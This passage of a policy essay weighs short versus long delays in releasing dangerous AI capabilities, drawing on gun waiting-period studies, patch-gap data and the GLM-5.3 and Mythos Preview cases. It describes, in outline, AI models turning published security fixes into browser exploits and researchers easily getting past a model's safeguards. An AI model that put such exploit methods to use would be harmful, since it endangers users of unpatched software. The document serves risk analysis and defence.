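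Four months is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws. In biology, it might be enough to buy masks or persuade some DNA suppliers to tighten their checks, but it is too short for a new law to take effect or a new factory to open. Against a patient biological attacker, cutting the delay from twelve months to four could therefore remove most of the safety benefit, while excluded users would still suffer a third of the harm.

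Restricting biological answers may do little harm to begin with, because the most dangerous knowledge is a small part of what scientists need. BioTIER, SecureBio's test of AI models' refusals, contains 542 questions written by experts. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 249 of them for everyone and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and almost all of the 52 models tested answered nearly every one. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to the dangerous ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cyber, and that refusals do less harm to defenders in biology. A biological restriction could thus be worthwhile even if it prevents very little, especially since a single pandemic can kill millions.

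A broad restriction would be harder to justify, because the AI models that raise these concerns also speed up the design of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out. In the model with a single countermeasure, if excluding vaccine researchers moved the countermeasure's arrival from month six to month eight, a seven-month delay that would have removed half of the harm would remove none of it. Giving vetted researchers access to an AI model can instead bring that arrival forward. OpenAI supplies its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to biodefence partners in this way, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

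Refusals on closed models also work better against some attackers than others. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms while withholding practical details. It concluded that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, though experienced scientists might still benefit from the general advice. Both groups can turn to an open model a few months later. Even the most cautious open model SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, and SecureBio thinks closed models' safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

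### Handgun waiting periods

A delay works best against people who would change their minds while they wait, and the best evidence on how many would comes from American gun law. Many states have at some time made people wait between buying a handgun and collecting it, typically for two to seven days. Someone who has planned a killing for months can wait another week, so these laws should mainly prevent impulsive deaths.

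In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in other states. They adjusted for background checks and, in some versions of the analysis, for differences such as poverty and alcohol consumption. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

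States that chose to adopt waiting periods may have differed from the others in other ways. To reduce this problem, Luca and colleagues looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states for some or all of the time between 1994 and 1998. They again found 17% fewer gun homicides, along with 6% fewer gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun did not seem to kill with something else.

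Later research casts doubt on the homicide result. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in homicides from purchase delays. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) studied a six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. During the surge, homicide rates were 3% lower in states with purchase delays than in states where buyers could get a handgun immediately.

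The most serious challenge comes from the research institute RAND. In 2020, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, RAND researchers Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) then estimated the effects of ten gun policies together. They used year-to-year changes in the first five years after each law, whereas Luca and colleagues had compared averages before and after. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 1%, with a plausible range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, and put the probability of any reduction at 53%.

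The evidence on suicide is more consistent, though the size of the effect varies. Edwards and colleagues found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides and no significant increase in other suicides. Arnold and Priestley (2025), reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found a reduction of about 5%. Schell and colleagues estimated only 2%, with a 71% probability that there was any reduction. Luca and colleagues found an effect on suicides, but it disappeared when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Their homicide effect remained after that change, though it shrank from 17% to about 12% with the full set of controls.

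The largest estimates need some caution. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found 12% fewer gun suicides under waiting periods, with a further reduction for each extra day. But when states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other means rose by 12.6%, compared with 4.5% for gun suicides. Repealing a gun law is unlikely to have caused the larger rise in suicides by other means, so something else was probably changing in those states too. The paper also reports a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people but only 0.92 among everyone, which is hard to reconcile because white people are most of the population.

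Wisconsin repealed a 48-hour waiting period in June 2015, which allows a test of a shorter wait. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* compares Wisconsin with a weighted mix of states that kept their waiting periods and estimates that handgun suicides rose by about 30% over the next four years. The result is only just statistically significant and depends heavily on an unusual method, in which about a tenth of the estimate comes from Wisconsin's own comparison and the rest from comparisons for other states.

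Together, these studies make it likely that a wait of a few days prevents a small percentage of gun suicides, but whether it prevents homicides is uncertain. Impulsive purchases account for only part of the suicide risk. In *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, Cummings, Koepsell and colleagues compared 353 people who died by suicide and 117 homicide victims with similar people who had not died in these ways. Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer was associated with roughly double the risk of either kind of death. The risk stayed higher for more than five years, and a week's delay does little to prevent suicides that happen years after the purchase.

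### How far the comparison with guns carries

The gun studies support the idea that a short delay can prevent harm, but their strongest results concern people who harm themselves. AI developers withhold cyber and biological capabilities mainly to protect other people, so homicide is the closer comparison, and the evidence there is weaker. The comparison with guns hardly applies to someone who has spent a year preparing a biological attack. It applies better to hacking, especially now that AI can do in an evening what used to take years of training, a delay that worked rather like a long waiting period.

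A more important difference is that a handgun waiting period starts afresh for every buyer, whereas withholding an AI capability ends for everybody on the day an open model catches up. Suppose an angry person would misuse the capability if it were available, but calms down after a week. A three-month restriction stops everyone who becomes angry in about the first 84 days, but those who become angry in the last week can still act on it when the restriction ends. A twelve-month restriction stops everyone who becomes angry in the first 358 days. Cutting the restriction from twelve months to three therefore leaves about 23% of the benefit, and 25% of the cost of exclusion if that cost is steady. So for impulsive attackers the benefit and the cost shrink by almost the same proportion, provided impulses arise at a steady rate and don't surge when the capability first appears.

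A developer of a closed model could copy the gun laws more closely by making each new customer wait a few days before using the most dangerous functions. The wait would work against impulsive people as long as they couldn't get similar functions elsewhere. Arnold and Priestley's results suggest that such alternatives matter. According to ICPSR, waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, because people who lived closer could more easily get a gun across the border. Once a comparable open model is available, an impulsive attacker can download it without travelling.

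## Is harm concentrated in the first weeks, and does withholding prevent or postpone it?

A capability may do more harm in its first weeks of wide availability than later, because attackers can use it before anyone has adapted. Withholding it for a short time may only postpone those weeks until the withholding ends, so the early harm may be a weaker reason for a short delay than it seems.

### Why the first weeks may be the worst

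Old software contains undiscovered flaws that have accumulated over decades. The first people to search it with a better tool find many at once, and later searchers find fewer. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its public ledger listed 53 flaws whose details it had disclosed and 2,383 under embargo, according to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026). An embargo keeps the details secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws in the meantime. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat intelligence unit, expect discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the old code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

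Targets are also least prepared at the start. Software companies release many fixes monthly and roll them out in stages over several weeks. According to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), this routine assumes that a scarce expert needs weeks to turn a fix into an attack. That used to be roughly true. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, and attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis.

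Microsoft's warnings rest on similar assumptions. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview could crash Windows with 13 of them. A crash is only a step towards an attack, but an IT department that follows the ratings would patch these flaws last. The department can change its priorities once it learns that the ratings understate the risk, so this part of the harm should fade.

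Fixes create another early danger, because attackers can study a fix to find the mistake it corrects. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. For open-source software, the gap often starts before the release, since anyone can read the corrected code while the new version is still being prepared. For closed software, it usually starts on release day.

Clearing the backlog therefore gives attackers more fixes to study. By Talos's count, Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers who got an open model in October had far more fixes to study with it than they would have had in May.

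Attackers need time to adapt too, so the worst harm could come after the first weeks. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers still have to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. A gang that starts learning when the weights are released may do most of its damage months later.

### Harm that follows the calendar and harm that follows arrival

A delay works well when the peak in harm is tied to particular dates. For example, an attack that disrupts voting has to happen before the polls close. If a capability would otherwise become public six weeks before an election, a two-month delay prevents every attack of that kind on that election, and delaying another ten months doesn't prevent any more of them.

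A known repair schedule can have a similar effect. Suppose a software company publishes a large batch of fixes on the day that an open model would otherwise come out. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully in Verizon's latest annual data. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, whether or not the model is public, 80% are still unpatched after two weeks and 23% after three months.

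We can measure exposure by adding up the days that each machine stays unpatched while attackers have the model. If the number of unpatched machines halves at a steady rate, this total is proportional to the number still unpatched when the model is released, so a two-week delay avoids 20% of the exposure and a three-month delay avoids 77%. A twelve-month delay would avoid almost all of it, but excluded users would lose four times as much as in a three-month delay if they lose the same amount each month.

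Now suppose the peak comes whenever the capability arrives. A browser maker's release process leaves fixes visible for weeks before users get them. The company needs eight weeks to change this and doesn't start until the attacks begin. Once attackers have the capability, they compromise 10,000 users a week until the process changes and 2,000 a week afterwards.

Immediate release leads to 168,000 victims over the following year. If the developer withholds the model for four weeks, there are 160,000 victims by the end of that year. The delay saves 8,000 people because the year has four fewer quiet weeks, but all eight bad weeks still happen. Someone who looked only at the four weeks of withholding would count 40,000 victims prevented.

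That larger figure is correct if the browser maker starts work when the withholding starts. Half of the eight-week job is then finished when attackers get the model, so the bad period lasts four weeks instead of eight and the year's total drops to 128,000.

Let p(t) be the harm that attackers with the capability would do in calendar week t. If the harm depends only on the date, withholding the capability for L weeks from week T prevents p(T) + p(T + 1) + … + p(T + L − 1). If the harm depends only on the time since arrival, let q(u) be the harm in week u after arrival. The total is then q(1) + q(2) + … whatever the arrival date, so a delay postpones the harm without reducing it unless something makes q smaller.

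| Delay | Exposure avoided from one batch of fixes | Arrival peak avoided, no preparation | Arrival peak avoided, eight-week preparation under way | Cost to excluded users, as a share of the twelve-month cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20% | 0% | 25% | 4% |
| 3 months | 77% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 12 months | almost 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If harm peaks early, a short delay may therefore be much more worthwhile than a long one, or both may do almost nothing to reduce the peak. Which of these happens depends on whether anything improves during the delay.

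The example with the batch of fixes is optimistic in two ways. First, some machines never get the fix. The organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Second, more fixes keep coming. A delay from late August to late September would have let users install August's Windows fixes before attackers got the model, but attackers would then have got it soon after a batch of 975 new fixes. If discoveries do level off, the safest time for a release is after the heaviest months of patching, and a short delay could end during those months.

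Withholding a model may prevent attacks on the backlog of old flaws or only postpone them. If vetted users are already clearing the backlog, each week of withholding leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. If most of the work waits until defenders everywhere have the model, the backlog will be almost as large at a later release as at an earlier one. Flaws found early must also be patched, and by 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects but knew of patches for only 629.

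### From a published fix to a working attack

The best evidence on the patch gap comes from an Epoch AI experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiment tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model had only the information available when each version came out.

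GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a click or download. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the files that keep people logged in to websites. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

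The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including tests and a realistic offline environment, or an average of at least $17,000 for each version attacked. A criminal might spend less, but would still have to pay for preparation before any attack became cheap. This is another reason to expect the harm to build up over some weeks.

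The six successes were not independent either, because all the attacks on the most recent versions needed the same second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, and Firefox 159.0 fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. A single fix can evidently help a lot, though GLM-5.3 may find another flaw to use instead.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after around $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also don't say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

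Anthropic had studied the same danger in June, when Mythos Preview was still well ahead of any open model. Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, 18 days before users would have received the corrected version of Firefox. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, built exploits for two with its safeguards off.

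The models had no source code for the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits for them at about $2,000 each, and the other models built none. So in June Anthropic was withholding a capability for this kind of attack that its public models mostly lacked. The Firefox results are less alarming than Epoch AI's in one respect, because the exploits only had to work against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences.

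Mozilla had already begun to prepare by moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Epoch AI's attacks all came after this change. Before it, the median wait between publication and release was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. If an attacker needs two days to build an attack, a 19-day wait leaves 17 days to use it before the release, and a one-week wait leaves five. If every fix goes into the next weekly release, the change therefore cuts the time for using the attack by about 70%, though the attack remains possible.

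Firefox is also close to the best case, because it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines in a fleet and forces a restart on day 11. Medical devices and industrial controls can take far longer, because their owners may have to wait for a maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

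Developers could also shrink the gap by hiding each fix until they can ship it, as Ament and colleagues recommend. But this gives others more time to find the flaw. A post on the software blog jyn.dev recommends shorter embargoes for this reason, and argues that installing fixes is now harder than writing them. Both recommendations make sense if the hidden period is short.

### How long attackers and organisations take

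Outside the laboratory, attackers often exploit flaws within days of disclosure. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation between July and September 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers took three days on average to exploit high-severity flaws (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives much longer times for the 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of the year.

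| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security (Verizon) | November 2024 to October 2025 | Median time to patch a flaw fully | 43 days, up from 32 |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | 2025 | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | January to June 2026 | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 80 days |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | January to June 2026 | Exploited on or before the day of publication | 23% |
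| Pogorelec (Rapid7) | July to September 2026 | Exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% |
| Townsend (Rapid7) | July to September 2026 | Average time to exploitation, high-severity flaws | 3 days |

VulnCheck and Rapid7 almost certainly count different sets of flaws, so the table does not show a fall from 80 days to three over the summer. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in systems for managing websites, including many small plug-ins that attackers may not exploit for months. The median in VulnCheck's own data did fall by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed. It was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the figures for the two previous years.

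Most organisations can't patch this quickly. CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, while the median time to patch in Verizon's data was about a month and a half. Those data also end before AI sharply increased the number of fixes to install.

Attackers ignore most flaws, so the size of the backlog can make the danger look greater than it is. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws amounted to only 1.4% of newly published ones. Attackers had used a similar proportion of the flaws found with AI, 14 out of 1,061. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI on exploitation so far has been "real but modest". If attackers already have more flaws than they can use, as Saxe argues, thousands more may not cause much of a peak. An easy way to turn fixes into attacks could still cause one, because attackers could exploit their chosen flaws sooner, while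 more machines are unpatched.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds (Baptista and Chen).

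The two-week delay in releasing the weights was probably a small inconvenience for most people, because they could pay to use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still pending, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and prices for access through Z.ai's servers. Security teams that couldn't send their code to another company had to wait, as did anyone who needed the functions that Z.ai kept for verified users.

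Attackers may not have lost much either, because they could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's hosted version during the two weeks before the weights were released. When Ament and colleagues later attacked Firefox through hosted versions of the model, no provider refused, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim. Z.ai may have enforced stricter limits in August, and it can ban customers it catches, so the delay probably still hindered some attackers.

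By the time that article appeared, Z.ai had also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. According to the post on jyn.dev, people were running Flash on a graphics card that costs about $6,000, and its hacking ability was probably similar to the full model's or slightly lower. Nobody had published test scores to confirm that estimate.

In two weeks, organisations with automatic updates could install most of the fixes already published on 14 August. At the slower halving time of 43 days, the delay would have avoided about a fifth of the exposure from those fixes. It could hardly have cleared 2,383 embargoed flaws. The stronger safeguards don't seem to have achieved much, since Fasano and colleagues got past them easily. Axios reported that Z.ai also conceded it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

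The announcement may have been more useful than the delay, because it gave defenders two weeks' notice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Security teams could respond by bringing forward their updates, though there is no record of how many did.

Z.ai's model card listed 410,074 downloads of the weights in one month. That count can include automated and repeated downloads, and it doesn't show which downloads were by attackers and which were by defenders.

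### Attack rates before and after the weights appeared

No published attack figures isolate the effect of GLM-5.3's weights. VulnCheck's data stop in June, and Google's stop in August, just as the weights came out. Google's data show 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to fast attacks on flaws that already had fixes. So attackers were getting better at using the patch gap before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which makes it hard to attribute later attacks of the same kind to the model.

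Rapid7's figures cover July to September, but the weights were public for only about the last third of that period. Rapid7 found AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked but did not publish a breakdown by model. Talos compared a longer period with the year before and found that published flaws rose 105%, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. That comparison also mixes months before and after the release.

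Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories and one of the 1,415 in October's. Talos reported October's count on the day the fixes came out, so it mostly reflects attacks that began before the fixes were public. It is almost no evidence about attackers who use a published fix to work out how to exploit a flaw.

A moderate effect might not show up even in good monthly data. VulnCheck's 200 early exploits in half a year come to about 33 a month. If attackers exploit flaws independently, chance alone would often move that number by six in either direction, and occasionally by twelve. A rise of a third in the month after the release could therefore be chance. A flaw used against one company also counts the same as one used against a thousand.

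A better test would compare open-source software, where fixes are often visible before release, with closed software, where they usually aren't. If GLM-5.3 made the patch gap more dangerous, attacks on open-source programs between the fix and the release should have risen most after August. Researchers would have only about ten weeks of data before early November, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model may be stronger at this kind of work, and its release would make the effect of GLM-5.3 harder to isolate.

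## What did defenders do with their head start?

Vetted defenders had Mythos Preview for a little under five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The value of that head start depends on the flaws they fixed in that time, because a flaw that was found but not fixed is still just as useful to an attacker.

Economists had already studied a smaller version of this problem, in which the secret is a single software flaw. A researcher who finds one usually tells the vendor, then decides how long to keep it secret. Publishing at once lets attackers use the flaw before a patch exists, but never publishing gives the vendor little reason to hurry, and an attacker may find the same flaw independently. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who sets a protected period before the flaw becomes public, and a vendor who decides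 when to release the patch. The planner represents bodies such as CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure.

A longer protected period gives the vendor time to work more carefully on its patch, but less pressure to finish quickly. The vendor pays for any overtime, while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, so a vendor without a deadline tends to patch later than its customers would like.

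According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, the industry convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery. If a patch comes out sooner, the convention is to publish about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it.

Commey notes that giving a model to defenders first has the same structure as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Attackers may get a substitute model, just as they may rediscover a flaw, and vetted users have to deploy protection, just as a vendor has to patch. But CERT/CC can give a slow vendor another two weeks, while nobody can extend the defenders' head start once a rival has published its model's weights.

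The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, it runs from the first demonstration of a capability until the capability is widely accessible, and society needs that time to build resilience. Toner considers using it well more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that restricting AI gets harder as developers multiply and blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, so a list of newly discovered flaws does not yet count.

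### The chance of finishing in time

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start leads to protection. Suppose vetted defenders get a model today and the public gets it after a window of τ years. Defenders take 1/μ years on average to turn access into working protection, and sophisticated adversaries take 1/λS years on average to get a substitute. If both times are random, independent and exponentially distributed, the chance that a defender finishes before adversaries have a substitute and before the public release is

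μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

Suppose defenders take four months on average to deploy, attackers take five on average to get a substitute, and the window lasts five months. Then μ is 3 a year, λS is 2.4 a year and τ is 5/12 of a year. The first factor is 0.56 and the second is 0.89, so defenders have about a 50% chance of finishing first. Attackers get their substitute first about 40% of the time, and in the remaining 10% the public release comes before either side is ready.

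| Average deployment time | Average attacker wait | Window | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 5 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 5 months | 10 months | 55% |
| 2 months | 5 months | 5 months | 69% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 12 months | 74% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35% |

Doubling the window adds only five percentage points, because by month five either the defender or the attackers have usually finished. Halving the deployment time adds nineteen points. In the 11% case, which is Commey's own, a longer window barely helps, because even one that never ended would give a chance of only one in nine.

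In the last two rows, faster diffusion cuts both the window and the attackers' wait from twelve months to three. The chance of protection falls by about half, while a cost of exclusion that accrues at a steady rate falls by three quarters, so the shorter restriction has the better ratio of benefit to cost. This result depends heavily on the exponential distribution, which gives a defender who needs four months on average a 22% chance of finishing in the first month. A hospital that has to test a patch, get approval and wait for a maintenance window does not have that chance. If deployment always takes exactly four months and attackers take five on average, a five-month window protects the defender 45% of the time and a three-month window never does.

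The formula describes one representative deployment. It doesn't account for leaks from vetted users or patches that don't work. Nobody has measured μ for the Glasswing partners.

### Mozilla's April

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, then 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026. April's total was about the same as the previous fourteen months combined, which come to between 360 and 500 fixes if January 2026 resembled the months before it.

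Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 fixed in other releases, together nearly three quarters of the total. The remaining flaws, about 115, would have been a remarkable number for one month on their own. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and the rest came in about equal numbers from other AI models and from techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until it breaks.

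Mozilla credits better methods as well as better models. In February it had begun to build a system that tells a model where to look, makes it demonstrate each flaw, removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers. It developed the system with Opus 4.6, a public model, and could then switch to Mythos Preview with little effort. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* compares the 271 flaws with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped it fix in Firefox 148, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the methods also improved in between. An excluded company could have built such a system too, and a public model could have found many of its flaws.

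Fixing the flaws also took more work than finding them. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, though an attacker usually has to combine several such flaws to take over a computer.

Defenders had not found all of Firefox's defects by autumn, when Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six successive versions of the browser. Mozilla had written in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all, which may be right. One of Mozilla's older design changes may protect Firefox for longer than individual patches do. It closed off a whole route of escape from the browser's sandbox, the walled-off process that runs each website. Mozilla saw in its logs that AI models had tried that route many times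 and failed.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table combines figures from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May and 2 November with the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Date | Candidate flaws | Share of reviewed candidates confirmed | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
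|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 91% | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 91% | – | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 94% | 5,087 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The 94% applies only to the 6,376 candidates that outside security firms had reviewed. Nobody knows how many of the other 31,000 or so are real.

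The September count came less than two weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so maintainers had patched about 420 of these flaws by the end of the head start. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. But in that time Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports and learned of 532 more patches, or more than six reports for every patch.

In May, Anthropic gave separate figures for the most serious flaws. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, confirming 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as that severe. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It offered three explanations: the 90-day period had barely begun, maintainers sometimes patch without announcing it, and the people who fix software were already overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.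 Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the typical wait is longer.

By November the first explanation was much weaker for the early reports. Maintainers were still overloaded, and Anthropic's own reports added to their work. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to them, without an outside firm's check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still waiting. If other projects are like curl, far fewer of the unpatched reports describe dangerous flaws than their number suggests, but volunteers still have to read every report to find them.

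Duplicates make up another part of the pile. VulnCheck counted two in September and 1,670 in November, against 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Some may be flaws that Claude reported twice. Others are probably flaws that somebody else found while Anthropic's report waited in a queue, and Garrity had identified 18 that maintainers patched before Anthropic told them. Disclosure economists worry about this kind of independent rediscovery. When honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers presumably can too.

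Critics have put the number of repairs much lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of only 217 fixes in seven months. That figure comes from the ledger, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches, while its dashboard showed 629 on the same day. Neither figure can be the total for Glasswing, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one release. The critics are right that Anthropic has published conflicting numbers, but 217 understates how much defenders repaired.

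The partners' own repairs are harder to count. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic said partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but this figure comes from a survey of only some partners and counts flaws found, not fixed. Fixes also appear to have increased greatly. Anthropic said in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

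None of these figures measures how many computers received the fixes. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as "patched" once maintainers have released a fix, which, as Anthropic notes, doesn't guarantee wide installation. Waiting for a fix to be released and installed can use up most of a head start. If a maintainer took the full 90 days to release a fix and organisations then took the median of 43 days in Verizon's data to install it, 133 days would pass before half of them had it. GLM-5.3's weights came out only about 143 days after Glasswing launched, so Anthropic would have had to report the flaw by about 17 April for half of the organisations to have the fix by then. If the maintainer released a patch in two weeks, Anthropic could have reported the flaw as late as early July.

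Attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or attackers may never have had much interest in these flaws. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that remain secret.

### Whom the fixes protect

The case for giving a model to a few large organisations depends on how much of their repair work also benefits others. A school outside Glasswing benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but other banks gain nothing directly when JPMorgan repairs a program that only JPMorgan uses.

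Anthropic favoured software with very wide reach when choosing where to put the model, so that a single repair would protect the most outsiders. The scans of open-source code covered still more shared software, such as wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge certificates and put up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a device is safe only after its manufacturer builds the new version into an update and the owner installs it.

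The line between shared and private code is not always clear. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't install Cloudflare's code, but they use its service, so they benefit as soon as Cloudflare fixes a bug.

As a rough example, suppose a hospital has no access to the model, and 60% of its risk comes from shared software and 40% from its own programs and settings. Vetted users produce fixes that remove half of the risk in the shared software, and the hospital installs four fifths of them, so its total risk falls by 24%. With access, it might also have removed half of the risk in its own systems, which would have lowered the total by another 20 percentage points. It therefore misses a little less than half of the protection it could have had. If it installs only a fifth of the fixes, its risk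 falls by only 6%, and attackers can study the published fixes to work out how to break into the machines it hasn't updated.

A patched library stays patched after the lag ends, so spillovers of this kind have a lasting effect, both reducing the harm of exclusion and increasing the safety benefit of withholding. But they arrive late, because a fix has to pass through a vendor and an update before it reaches the hospital. A very short lag may therefore end with excluded users having borne the harm of exclusion but received few of the fixes.

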